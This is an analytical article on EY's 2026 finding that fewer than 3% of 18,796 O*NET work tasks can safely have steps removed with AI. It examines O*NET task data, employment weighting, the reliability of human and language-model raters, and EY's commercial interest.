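# EY's finding that fewer than 3% of work tasks can be safely simplified with AI

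## What EY found and what it published

The professional services firm EY found that fewer than 3% of 18,796 work tasks in 923 US occupations met its criteria for using artificial intelligence (AI) to remove steps without raising the risk of errors. In this analysis, a task is one statement of work that belongs to an occupation, such as checking invoices, and a step is a single action within a task, such as an approval, a review or a data entry. *Az AI gyorsíthatja a vállalati működést, de a kontroll nélküli automatizálás kockázatos* (Store Insider, 2026) reported the finding in the Hungarian trade press on 27 November, and *Fewer Than 3% of Work Tasks Can Be Simplified With AI* (Gaál, 2026) gave an English account in the Budapest Business Journal on 1 December.

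EY, short for Ernst & Young, is a network of firms. EY (2026) says it offers assurance (mainly auditing accounts), consulting, tax, strategy and transaction services in more than 150 countries and territories. Each member firm is a separate legal entity, and the central UK company, Ernst & Young Global Limited, does not serve clients. Both articles credit the analysis only to "EY", so it is unclear which member firm did the work.

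The Hungarian firm, at least, has a commercial interest in the subject. In September 2024 it opened an AI business in Budapest, which EY (2024) said would offer a full range of AI consultancy and delivery to Hungarian clients and multinational companies. Erik Slooten, one of the two partners whom the press quoted on the 3% finding, joined EY at that point and leads the business, which trades as EY AI Confidence. EY's *Shape your future with Confidence in AI* lists services that include made-to-order generative AI applications, predictive models, supply-chain optimisation and managed services. The firm earns money when clients adopt AI and can earn more when they want advice on controlling it. This incentive does not obviously favour a low figure over a high one, although a finding that most tasks need some expert thought before anyone removes a step does suit a consultancy.

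### The published figures

EY took its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the work they involve. The two articles give the same numbers.

| Figure | What it counts | Employment-weighted? |
|---|---|---|
| 18,796 | Tasks that EY examined | No |
| 923 | Occupations to which those tasks belong | No |
| 96.7% | Share of US employment in those occupations | Does not apply |
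| Fewer than 3% | Tasks that met EY's criteria for removing steps without raising the risk of errors | Not stated |
| 27% | Tasks for which stronger existing safeguards are a possible measure | Yes |
| 24% | Tasks for which workflow redesign is a possible measure | Yes |
| 23% | Tasks for which new checkpoints are a possible measure | Yes |

If the 3% is a plain count of tasks, it amounts to at most 563. The 923 occupations include 96.7% of American workers, but the listed tasks may not cover the same share of the work those people do. None of the data describes work in Hungary, where EY publicised the result.

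In the last three rows, a safeguard is an existing control that prevents or catches errors, such as a spending limit above which a manager must approve, or a second reader for a contract. Strengthening it might mean lowering the spending limit once AI drafts the purchase orders. Workflow redesign means changing the order of the steps, or who does them, when AI is introduced. A checkpoint is a new point at which work stops until a person or a separate system has checked it. EY proposed all three as possible measures, so the 27% is not a count of tasks whose current safeguards are failing.

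These three shares are weighted by employment, so occupations with more workers count for more. They add up to 74%, but they overlap because one task may need more than one change. The weighted share of tasks that need at least one change is therefore between 27%, if the overlap is complete, and 74%, if there is none. Neither article gives the exact figure, though Store Insider wrote that most tasks done with AI may need a redesigned workflow or additional checks, which would put it above half.

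However much the three measures overlap, at least roughly a quarter of the weighted tasks fall under none of them. The tasks that met the criteria for removing steps can account for only a small part of that share, unless they are in unusually large occupations. The rest may be tasks in which AI has little part to play, such as laying bricks or lifting a patient, but this is a guess that EY's published numbers can neither confirm nor rule out.

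### Speeding up, automating and removing a step

The finding concerns the use of AI to remove steps from work. People can easily confuse this with two more familiar uses of AI, so an example may help. An employee buys a train ticket for a work trip. She photographs the receipt and types the amount into a form, her manager approves the claim, a finance clerk retypes the amount into the accounts, and the company pays her back.

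AI can speed up steps without removing any of them or changing who is responsible for them. For example, a system reads the photograph and suggests the amount, and the employee confirms it before she sends the form. The manager gets a one-line summary of the claim instead of three attachments.

AI can also automate a step. The claim still needs approval, but software, not the manager, checks it against the company's travel policy and approves it. Whether more errors get through depends on how well the software does what the manager used to do. It may be better at spotting a receipt submitted twice and worse at detecting that a trip never took place.

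Removing a step means that nobody and nothing performs it any more. Suppose the company drops the approval and sends each claim straight to payment. A $48 ticket that somebody entered as $480 now costs the company $432, unless a person further along happens to notice. Now suppose that the company keeps the approval and drops the clerk's retyping, because the AI system already writes the approved amount into the accounts. Probably nothing goes wrong. The retyping existed only to move a number from one place to another, and it brought typing mistakes of its own. (If the clerk had been querying odd claims along the way, the company has lost a check that it did not know it had.)

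In EY's finding, "simplification" means this last use of AI, removing one or more steps. Gaál reports EY's view that a company may have little trouble dropping paperwork that serves no purpose, but that a specialist's review or sign-off can stop a mistake before anyone bases a further decision on it. Store Insider adds that the steps at issue are those that slow work down, and that an expert's review has value even when it takes time.

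Automating a step and removing it can be hard to tell apart in practice. When software reads the receipt, the employee has one less step to do, but the data entry still takes place. It would help to know whether EY counted such cases as removal, since a broader definition would put more tasks in the 3%.

### Why "AI can do only 3% of work" is a misreading

The Budapest Business Journal accurately reported in its headline that fewer than 3% of tasks can be simplified with AI without raising the risk of errors. Without the condition about errors, the headline would sound like a claim about what AI can do. A careless paraphrase could then turn it into "AI can do only 3% of work", which EY did not find.

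A task can fail EY's criteria even when AI does nearly all of it. For example, an AI system could do most of the work of an expense claim by filling in the form, checking the claim against the travel policy and posting the amount to the accounts. Claiming expenses would still fall outside the 3% if the only steps left to remove were ones that catch errors.

EY's other figures also make little sense if the finding is misread to mean that AI is useless in all but 3% of tasks. EY proposes stronger safeguards, redesigned workflows and new checkpoints for roughly a quarter of tasks each. Companies consider these measures when they bring AI into a task, so EY would have no reason to propose them for tasks where AI was useless.

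Estimates of what AI could do are much higher. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated in November 2025 that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US work hours. EY had concluded earlier, in *The impact of GenAI on the labor market*, that most US jobs could have moderate to high exposure to AI, where exposure measures how much of a job AI could technically do or speed up. Both results are consistent with the finding of under 3%, because a company can automate much of its work and still keep every approval and review.

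The finding also does not show that the other 97% of tasks are too dangerous for AI. EY's criteria concern the removal of steps, and a company that uses AI only to speed up a task keeps its safeguards. A task that fails the criteria is not necessarily risky. It may fail because its slow steps catch errors, but presumably also because it has no step that AI could make unnecessary. The published share does not separate these cases.

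In its Hungarian coverage, Store Insider first gives the figure as 3% of "processes". A business process usually contains several tasks. The count of 18,796 refers to tasks, as the article later makes clear, and so does the percentage.

### What the EY partners said and recommended

Slooten, whom both articles identify as the EY partner responsible for AI services, warned against assuming that "everything that can be automated should be automated". He said this approach carries significant risks and does little for performance. He expects companies to gain an advantage over competitors by redesigning how they work and deciding where they still need human oversight. In the Hungarian text, but not the English one, he also advises companies to bring in an experienced expert to determine what they can entrust to AI, a service that EY sells.

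According to Gaál, Mihály Zala, the partner responsible for IT and technology consulting, sees the risk growing when AI systems carry out multi-step tasks, make decisions or take actions across connected systems. Such systems are usually called AI agents. A wrong input or assumption can then spread quickly unless a checkpoint catches it. In the expense example, an agent that mistook Hungarian forints for dollars could pay the claim, post it to the accounts and adjust the travel budget before anyone looked at it. A chatbot that made the same mistake would only have shown someone a wrong number.

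In his fuller remarks in Store Insider, Zala argued that the faster and more independently AI systems work, the more a company needs points where it can stop faulty data, assumptions or decisions. Removing those checks for efficiency also lets a bad command spread faster. He wanted companies to work out exactly where they can safely speed up and where they should deliberately slow down, rather than remove every obstacle from a process.

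Both partners were giving a professional opinion. Neither article links their remarks to specific results from the 18,796 tasks, and EY's published figures do not separate AI agents from simpler tools. Zala's point about errors spreading through connected systems is plausible, but the 3% figure is not evidence for it.

EY's general advice is that a company should establish what each step in a workflow does before automating it, and fit its use of AI to the purpose and the risk of that step. Routine activities that are easy to check and add no real value are the ones it considers fit for simplification. Beyond that it makes three recommendations:

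- Expand the authority of AI to make decisions gradually.
- Keep human review for decisions that carry a higher risk.
- Build in a way to stop an automated process quickly.

The list follows the English article, which joins the items with "and". In the Hungarian article, a company should either keep human review for higher-risk decisions or build in a way to stop the process quickly. A company with a stop button and no reviewer would therefore satisfy the Hungarian version but not the English one. Only EY's original wording could show which it meant.

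### What the press reports leave out

No report or press release from EY itself has been found in English or Hungarian, so the public account of the analysis comes from these two articles. They give the same figures, and their quotations have much the same content, which suggests that both drew on one announcement. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what EY announced but does little to show that the analysis is sound.

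The most serious omission is the criteria. Store Insider calls them strict, but neither article lists them, even though the finding is about how many tasks met them. The articles also don't specify who or what judged the tasks. Human experts, EY's consultants or an AI model reading the task descriptions could each have done it, and they might well have disagreed.

It is also unclear how capable an AI system EY had in mind, or when it did the analysis. AI advanced so fast in 2026 that a judgment from early in the year could differ from one made in November. The exact share is missing too. "Fewer than 3%" could mean 2.9% or 1%, which on a plain count would be about 545 tasks or about 188. Neither article names any of the tasks that passed, so a company cannot check whether its own work is among them.

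## How the tasks were listed and weighted

EY took its 18,796 tasks from O\*NET, so the finding doesn't cover anything O\*NET leaves out. People use the database for career guidance, workforce planning and research, but it was not designed to show which steps of a task a company could drop.

### Who supplies and rates the task statements

The Employment and Training Administration, an agency of the US Department of Labor, surveys people who work in an occupation or experts who know it well. Respondents rate each task on an existing list written by someone else. They can also write in tasks they think are missing, as O\*NET explained on its website in 2009.

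Respondents rate whether a task is relevant to the job, how important it is and how often they do it. O\*NET's *Task Categories* lists seven answers for frequency, from once a year or less to hourly or more. According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, the file that holds the task list, a task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents rate it relevant and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 5. Other rated tasks are "supplemental".

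The file assigns each task to exactly one occupation. It has 18,796 entries, the same number EY examined, so EY evidently included the supplemental tasks. In an unweighted count, a duty that few people in an occupation perform has the same weight as the main part of the job.

The groups of respondents can be small. For the occupation of survey researcher, O\*NET relied on 25 or 26 occupational experts per task. If 26 experts are weighted equally, an important task is core when 18 consider it relevant (69%) and supplemental when only 17 do (65%), so one expert's answer can decide its status.

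In the edition that appears to match EY's list, O\*NET's *Task Ratings* covers only 894 of the 923 occupations. An analyst who wanted to weight tasks by importance or frequency would have had to leave out the other 29 occupations or estimate their ratings. O\*NET has since raised the number of occupations covered to 911.

The number of tasks also helps date EY's analysis. O\*NET had 18,797 tasks in edition 30.0, which includes data from August 2025, and 18,796 in editions 30.1 and 30.2. Edition 31.0, which researchers were already using in October 2026, has 18,838. If EY used edition 30.1 or 30.2, it did the analysis after August 2025, but the possible dates still span more than a year. EY's list was slightly out of date when the press reported the finding, but the 42 extra tasks would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the result even if all of them met EY's criteria.

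Each edition of O\*NET updates only some of the occupations. Edition 25.0, published in 2020, had new survey data for 100 occupations. At 100 a year, updating all 923 would take more than nine years. The wording of tasks can change faster, and the next edition added or revised task statements for 127 occupations. Still, *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) criticises the data for infrequent updates and small samples, and draws the same kinds of information from job advertisements instead. Some of the task statements EY used may well describe work as people did it before generative AI.

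### What a task statement leaves out

O\*NET's core tasks for survey researchers include these two, quoted in full:

- "Consult with clients to identify survey needs and specific requirements, such as special samples."
- "Support, plan, and coordinate operations for single or multiple surveys."

The second could cover several months of work by a dozen people. Neither mentions an approval, a review or a second reader, although a research company would probably have all three between the first client meeting and the final report.

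A third core task is to "prepare and present summaries and analyses of survey data". In one company, an analyst builds the tables, a colleague recalculates the percentages and a project leader approves the report. In another, the analyst sends the tables straight to the client. The statement fits both companies. With reliable software, the first might be able to drop the recalculation, while the second has no such check and might be wise to add one.

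Some checks do appear in O\*NET as separate tasks. Survey researchers, for example, have a task of monitoring a survey's progress and response rates. A manager's approval may appear under the manager's occupation, but O\*NET's task list does not link it to the work being approved. Someone who reads only the survey researcher's tasks can easily miss a check that someone else performs.

The problem also arises outside survey research. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), who studied which tasks workers want AI agents to take on, discuss a credit analyst's task that involves analysing data, evaluating risk and reaching a decision. The task statement implies these steps but does not set them out in sequence.

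O\*NET links tasks to "detailed work activities", but most of these are broader than the tasks. There are roughly 2,000 of them, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, so many occupations share the same ones. Each detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity, which belongs to one general activity, as described in O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*. An analyst who follows these links moves further from the steps of a particular job.

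The same activity can also involve different work in different occupations. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions". A casino cashier does this by handling cash and might need a second person to count it, while an online merchant confirms orders by email and might need a system that spots duplicate orders.

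The links are more helpful when a task bundles several kinds of work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give the example of a chiropractor's diagnosis, which O\*NET treats as one task and links to three activities: gathering information from patient histories, examining patients and diagnosing their conditions. They split tasks this way because AI models rated bundled tasks inconsistently. However, the three activities do not show whether anyone reviews the diagnosis. Most tasks cannot be split this way because they link to only one activity. O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* has 23,850 links for the 18,796 tasks. Every task has at least one link, so at least 73% have only one.

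Anyone who uses O\*NET to judge whether a company can remove steps must therefore infer what the steps are. For example, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) builds an index by having an AI model rate how exposed tasks are to AI. The instructions tell the model to break each task into subtasks and assess them one by one. If no relevant news reports accompany the task, the model is told to "rely entirely on your expert reasoning". EY's analysts, or an AI model they used, would have needed to do something similar.

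Such judgments vary, even when the question is simpler than EY's. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga asked three AI models how much reasoning and physical skill each task requires and whether rules restrict who may do it. In a test on 420 tasks, independent ratings agreed about 75% of the time. Agreement rose to about 91% after the models considered one another's reasoning. To answer EY's question, a rater must imagine the steps in a task, decide which ones AI makes unnecessary and work out which of those were catching errors. Raters are unlikely to agree more often on that without detailed instructions.

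### How employment weighting works

A plain count gives every task the same weight, whether 2,000 or 2 million people do it. Employment weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to occupations with more workers. O\*NET's task files do not include the number of workers, so an analyst has to get it from another source, usually the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Suppose there are only two occupations. Occupation A has 1,000,000 workers and 10 tasks, 1 of which a company can simplify. Occupation B has 100,000 workers and 30 tasks, 6 of which a company can simplify. The share of simplifiable tasks is 10% in A and 20% in B, and there are several ways to combine these shares into one figure.

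| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 7 ÷ 40 | 17.5% |
| Weighted, with tasks counted equally within each occupation | (10% × 1,000,000 + 20% × 100,000) ÷ 1,100,000 | 10.9% |
| Weighted, with every task given its occupation's full workforce | (1 × 1,000,000 + 6 × 100,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000,000 + 30 × 100,000) | 12.3% |

The plain count is the highest because B supplies three quarters of the tasks but only 9% of the workers. The second row weights each occupation only by the size of its workforce. In the third, B regains some weight only because O\*NET divides its work into more statements. The second method is usually easier to defend, since a longer list does not mean people do more work. EY's published figures do not show which method it used.

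Weighting can also raise a percentage. If A had 100,000 workers and B had 1,000,000, the second method would give 19.1%. It is therefore impossible to tell whether weighting would raise or lower EY's figure of under 3%, if that figure is not already weighted.

Neither a plain count nor an employment-weighted share measures hours worked. Suppose everyone works the same hours and B's six simplifiable tasks take up a fifth of its workers' time. If A's one simplifiable task takes up 1% of its workers' time, simplifiable tasks account for 2.7% of all hours in the two occupations. If it takes up half their time, the figure is 47%, even though the number of tasks and workers is the same.

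O\*NET's frequency ratings only partly show how workers divide their time, because they measure how often workers do a task, not how long it takes. A clerk may do a one-minute task several times a day and a three-week task once a year. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, used the ratings of 12,495 tasks to estimate how each occupation divides its work. Their estimates are shares of time only if all tasks within an occupation take equally long each time someone does them. That assumption may be reasonable for some jobs but is clearly wrong for the clerk.

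Even a perfect record of hours per task would not show how much time simplification saves. A company that removes one approval from a ten-hour task may save five minutes of work and two days of waiting, but the waiting would not be recorded as hours worked.

### What happened when researchers interviewed workers

A Stanford project called TaskNet tested how complete O\*NET's lists are by asking workers to describe their jobs from scratch. Wang, Haupt and colleagues published the results in *TaskNet* (2026), National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35987.

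The team interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and collected 2,726 reports of tasks. It used AI to help combine these into 202 task statements, which O\*NET's analysts accepted. Another 318 workers then rated the statements for relevance and importance. Nordqvist (2026) cautions in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that the analysts' acceptance does not mean O\*NET has added all the statements to its database.

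Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing description. O\*NET listed only 118 tasks for the six occupations. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reported that TaskNet matched 75% of those 118, leaving about 30 unmatched. Workers may rarely or no longer do the unmatched tasks, or the interviewees may not have mentioned them.

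The researchers also compared both lists with reports from workers they had not drawn on to build TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of the reported tasks and O\*NET 79%. The gap was much smaller for job advertisements, where TaskNet matched 72.5% of the listed activities and O\*NET 70.2%. Advertisements are an imperfect test because employers may leave out routine duties that workers mention in an interview. Still, the smaller gap suggests that TaskNet's advantage depends a good deal on the source used to check it.

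When the team used the fuller lists to estimate exposure to AI, some estimates rose and others fell. EY's percentage could also rise or fall with fuller lists. Suppose an occupation has 20 listed tasks, and one of them (5%) meets EY's criteria. Interviews then uncover 13 more, roughly the rate at which TaskNet found new tasks. The share falls to 3% if none of the new tasks meets the criteria, and rises to 12% if three do. Six occupations are too few to show which way the overall figure would move.

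AI adoption created or reshaped five tasks, according to a research post cited by EconoTimes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. One was reviewing AI-generated legal material. An analysis based on an older task list could easily overlook this new work.

### What US task lists can tell employers elsewhere

Although O\*NET describes American jobs, its task statements are a useful starting point for a Hungarian employer. In both countries, accountants reconcile accounts and survey researchers consult clients. A manager in Budapest could take the O\*NET list for an occupation, ask employees which of the tasks they do, and add any that are missing. American employers would need to do the same, since the lists do not describe any particular company.

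The lists are much less informative about steps. Hungarian businesses, for example, must electronically send the tax authority data on the invoices they issue. American businesses do not have to do this, so preparing invoices can involve a step in Hungary that it lacks in the United States. Professional licences and rules on who may sign a document also differ between countries. A step that an American company could safely remove might be a legal requirement in Hungary, or the reverse.

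EY's weighted percentages also reflect how many Americans work in each occupation, so they may not apply to other countries. If Hungary had 40,000 workers in occupation A from the earlier example and 60,000 in occupation B, its weighted share of simplifiable tasks would be 16% instead of 10.9%, even if the tasks were identical.

Differences in employment between countries can matter a lot. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a 2023 study by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond that used employment data from 48 countries. It found that 0.4% of employment faced automation in low-income countries, compared with 5.5% in high-income ones. Hungary is a high-income country, so the gap between it and the United States is probably smaller than that.

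A Hungarian version of EY's percentages would need Hungarian employment figures and a way to match American occupations to local ones. Occupations are usually matched through ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, but Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note that its task lists are less detailed than O\*NET's. A single employer doesn't need national figures or occupation matching, because it can list the steps of its own tasks and use its own staff numbers and hours. This would give it more information than a national average could.

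## How to read and test the 3% figure

Readers can test much of EY's finding without EY's data. They can check part of it with arithmetic on the published shares. For the rest, they can use recent research on how much ratings of work tasks depend on who or what does the rating.

### The count

On a plain count, at most 563 tasks passed. Even if each belonged to a different occupation, at least 360 of the 923 occupations would have none. So a manager who goes through one job and finds no step to remove may not have missed anything.

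It is unclear from the press reports whether the 3% is weighted by employment. Gaál and Store Insider mention employment weighting only for the 27%, 24% and 23%, so the 3% is more likely a plain count of tasks, though a journalist shortening an announcement could easily have dropped the detail. If EY did weight the 3%, it could in principle represent a few dozen tasks in very large occupations or more than a thousand in small ones.

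### The overlap

Between 27% and 74% of tasks need at least one of EY's three measures, depending on how much the groups overlap. If they overlapped only by chance, the share would be about 57% (1 − 0.73 × 0.76 × 0.77).

The real overlap might be larger than chance would produce, because a task where errors do serious damage may need both a stricter approval and a new checkpoint. But a company that can strengthen an existing safeguard has less need of a new one, which could make the overlap smaller. Store Insider's remark that most tasks may need changes points to the upper half of the range.

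If all the published shares have the same base, the three measures and the tasks that passed together account for less than 77% of tasks. That leaves more than 23% in none of the reported groups, though rounding could lower this by a point or two. If most tasks do need a change, the unreported group is still smaller than 50%.

EY has not described this group, so what follows is inference. Besides physical work that doesn't involve AI, it may include tasks that AI speeds up while the existing safeguards remain good enough, so a company has nothing to remove or add. EY may also have set aside tasks that its raters could not judge from a single sentence.

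EY's total includes tasks that have no role for AI, so the 3% figure depends partly on how many of these there are. According to figures in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, GPT-4 put about 45% of O\*NET tasks in the lowest class of exposure in ratings from 2023. If none of those tasks could pass EY's criteria, the 563 tasks that passed would be about 5% of the rest. That percentage might be more relevant to an office with little physical work.

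### The threshold

Store Insider wrote that tasks had to meet more than one strict condition. When tasks must meet several conditions at once, the share that passes is almost certain to be small. The table shows what that share would be if the conditions were independent. It illustrates the effect and does not reproduce EY's method, because EY has not published the number of conditions or how many tasks met each.

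| Share of tasks that meet each condition | 2 conditions | 4 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 36% | 13% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |

If 40% of tasks meet each of four independent conditions, fewer than 3% meet all four. If 60% meet each condition, about one in eight meet all four, so a modest change in how strictly raters read each condition could raise the result about fivefold. Real conditions are rarely independent, however. Routine tasks are often easy to check as well, and if the same 40% of tasks met all four conditions, 40% would pass.

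Gao and Huang (2026) published a strict set of scoring rules in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*. Four language models scored 2,087 detailed work activities from 0 to 3 for AI capability and from 1 to 5 for risk, meaning the harm a failure could cause. An activity gets the full automation score only if capability is 3 and risk is no higher than 2. A risk of 5 reduces the automation score to zero, however capable the AI is.

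A task then takes the score of its lowest-scoring activity. In Gao and Huang's example, a task has five activities, of which four score 1 and one scores 0. The average would be 0.8, but the task gets 0. They justify this by arguing that one critical failure can destroy the value of the whole task. (The rule makes no difference to the large majority of O\*NET tasks, which link to only one activity.)

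When Gao and Huang made their rules more lenient or stricter, occupations' scores rose or fell, but their ranking hardly changed. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, saw a similar effect in British jobs. They asked a model whether AI could save at least 25% of the time a task takes, then raised the threshold to 50%. The share of jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of tasks stayed much the same.

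An assumption about the AI system can also set a threshold implicitly. *Who Counts as Exposed?* gives partial credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software, deeper integration or the ability to interpret images. One version of its index places 8.6 million US workers in highly exposed occupations if such tasks get no credit, and 45 million if they get full credit. The researchers consider the amount of credit to be a normative choice that data cannot settle.

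EY must have faced something similar. In the expense claim described earlier, the clerk's retyping becomes unnecessary only if the AI system can write to the accounts. More tasks would pass if EY assumed that connection, but the press reports don't mention what it assumed.

### The rating

Reading 18,796 task statements carefully is slow and expensive for people, so many recent studies use language models for most of it. Researchers write a rubric that defines the possible scores and how to choose between them. A person or model uses it to score each task, and the researchers often average scores from several raters. They may then compare a sample of the model's scores with scores given by people.

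*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the most cited example, a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. Human and model judges decided whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. *Who Counts as Exposed?* later asked seven models a similar question, using two sets of instructions, and collected roughly 263,000 responses.

EY may have used people, models or both. Using people would not have guaranteed a reliable result. In a human audit for *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), coders scored 200 randomly chosen O\*NET statements. The reliability was 0.48 for a single coder and 0.79 for the average of four coders, where 1 is perfect. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues recruited 52 AI experts to judge what AI can do and how much human involvement tasks need. The experts' agreement was 0.54 on AI capability and 0.51 on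 human involvement, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

Models match people well on some questions. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of 171 tasks with human ratings, found much the same pattern, and then used the model to rate about 10,000 tasks. However, these ratings were about meaningful work and the traits that workers and developers emphasise, which is very different from judging what could go wrong if a company dropped a review.

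Gao and Huang's comparison is more relevant because it covers risk. They asked 31 experts to score 100 of the work activities. The experts ranked the activities by AI capability much as the models did, with a correlation of 0.88 (0.83 in another passage of the paper). On risk, the correlation was only 0.57 for technology experts and 0.53 for experts in management, law and related fields.

The gap between the two expert groups' risk ratings and the models' varied with how much the models disagreed with one another. Where the models disagreed most, the management group's average risk rating was 2.86 and the models' was 2.51. Where the models all agreed, their average was slightly higher than the experts', at 3.80 against 3.65. Gao and Huang chose the activities partly by how much the models disagreed, so a random sample might produce a different correlation. Still, if EY relied on models that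 underrated risk in ambiguous cases, it counted too many tasks as safe to simplify, and the correct share is even lower than the published one.

Raters agree far more when they have finished work and specific criteria in front of them. In *MKA* (2026), an AI rater checked professional work on 50 tasks and agreed with human raters on 96.2% of pass-or-fail verdicts, while the humans agreed with one another on 99.8%. Raters can also agree closely on simple questions about task descriptions. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), pairs of models agreed about 94% to 95% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether physical demands put a task out of AI's reach.

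Even that accuracy might be too low for a group as small as EY's. The AI rater in *MKA* differed from the human majority on 3.8% of criteria. If 3.8% of EY's final verdicts were wrong, about 714 tasks would be in the wrong group. That is more than the number that passed, which is at most 563 if the 3% is a plain count of tasks. The true share could be higher or lower than EY reported, depending on whether most of the errors were tasks wrongly failed or wrongly passed.

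#### Changing the model or the prompt

Henseke and colleagues tested how much ratings depend on the rater by giving nine models the same instructions for rating the same 1,100 task-occupation pairs. They then weighted the results by how important British workers said the tasks were. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

The models' ratings agreed much better on which tasks were more exposed. The next table shows how closely one rating's task order matched another's when the researchers changed a single feature.

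| What differed between the ratings | Agreement on the order (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Only random variation, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Only random variation, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Small changes to the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |
| Company that made the model | 0.756 |

EY's headline figure is a level, and levels varied a lot in this test. A ranking of tasks from the same analysis would probably be more trustworthy than the percentage. A company could use the ranking to decide which tasks to examine first, even if it doubted that exactly those 3% were safe to simplify.

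In Henseke and colleagues' data, averaging nine models raised the reliability of the order to 0.96, from 0.75 for one model. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the models share. If they had all learned from similar articles that approvals are mere bureaucracy, all nine would give the same wrong answer.

How the model is prompted also affects its ratings. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost identical ratings when it rated 100 tasks twice (agreement of 0.97). When it received 25 tasks at a time instead of one, agreement with its one-at-a-time ratings was only 0.60. Batches of 25 would reduce EY's 18,796 requests to 752, so anyone who pays per request has a clear reason to use them. The paper also reports that telling the model it was a coding agent with tools raised the average rating from 1.33 to 1.64.

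### The outcome

Even if all raters agreed, EY would not have measured an error rate. A rater who reads the statement about presenting survey data can only guess which mistakes a colleague's recalculation catches. That colleague may catch several mistakes a week at one company and sign off without looking at another.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) came closer to testing real work. Language models attempted 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks, and people with experience of the job graded the results. A grade of 1 meant someone would have to redo the work from scratch, and the main analysis counted 7 or higher as a success. These grades are better evidence of what AI can do than ratings of task descriptions, but they don't show what happens to errors when a company uses the output and drops a review.

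To find out, a company would have to compare escaped errors with and without the step. An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches a customer, a payment or a later decision. For example, a company might pay 10,000 invoices a month, of which 200 contain an error. Its approval step catches 60% of these, so 80 escape. The company then introduces an AI system that reduces faulty invoices to 70.

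| Process | Faulty invoices | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, with the approval | 200 | 80 |
| With AI and the approval | 70 | 28 |
| With AI, without the approval | 70 | 70 |

If the company drops the approval, fewer errors escape than before it used AI, but two and a half times as many as if it had kept the approval. "Without raising the risk of errors" could refer to either comparison, and the approval could be removed only under the first. Neither press report makes clear which comparison EY used, and the choice could considerably change the share of tasks that count as safe to simplify.

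### EY's commercial interest

EY's clients may pay its consultants to design the measures in its finding. The firm had also been making a similar case for months. In June 2026, EY executives argued in Fortune (2026) for "intentional friction", or deliberate pauses that build confidence before someone acts. In September, EY (2026) announced a survey of senior AI executives, saying that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with autonomous AI.

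EY's website connects this argument to its services. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) discusses the risks of AI agents on a page that lists EY's technology-risk service as a related topic. Elsewhere, EY urges leaders to redesign workplaces so that people and AI can learn from each other. The 3% finding fits both messages well, but that does not make it wrong, since EY's consultants may have seen the same problems at many clients before anyone counted tasks.

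The finding could lose EY some business, because a client who heeds Slooten's warning against indiscriminate automation may cancel a large AI project. A firm that only wanted more AI projects would have had little reason to publicise such a low figure. But a client who cancels may still pay EY to review its workflows.

EY's incentive is a reason to look most closely at the choices it was free to make, especially how strict its conditions are. Strict conditions don't have to mean bad faith, since an analyst who works on failed controls every day may sincerely set stricter ones than an analyst who works on slow approvals.

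### What EY would have to publish

To repeat the analysis, an outside team would need the following from EY:

- The edition of O\*NET, and any tasks that EY excluded or could not rate.
- The definition of a step, including whether automating one counts as removing it.
- Every condition, its threshold, how EY combined the conditions, and the process against which it judged the risk of errors.
- The AI system that raters had to imagine, with its tools and its access to company software.
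- The raters: for people, their number and qualifications; for models, the exact versions, settings and prompts, and how many tasks each request contained.
- The result for each of the 18,796 tasks on each condition, with the reasons that raters gave.
- Tests of agreement between raters, including a comparison with people who do the work.
- The employment data, the method of weighting, and which of the published shares are weighted.

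Other researchers have shown that this is feasible. Gao and Huang made their code and data public. *Who Counts as Exposed?* did the same and kept every model response, so others can change the weights without running the models again. *The Delegation Divide* registered its choice of models before the main ratings. It also set a minimum level of agreement in advance and rejected batches of 25 when the results fell below it. It is too late for EY to register its choices in advance, but it could disclose whether it changed the conditions after seeing how many tasks passed.

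The task-by-task results would be worth publishing even if EY kept its prompts and software private. At five minutes each, one person could read all the tasks that passed (at most 563) in about 47 hours. Experienced workers could then judge whether the steps really were dispensable. They would also need a random sample of the tasks that failed, because a small rate of mistakes there could matter a great deal. If 2% of the failed tasks should have passed, EY missed about 365.

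## How the finding compares with other studies of work tasks

Researchers who start from much the same list of US tasks as EY have published figures ranging from 2.8% to 92%, mostly because they ask different questions. Some ask what AI could do. Others ask what workers already use it for, what workers want from it, or what a company could hand over to it after accounting for errors and legal liability. EY's question about removing steps is closest to the last of these but narrower.

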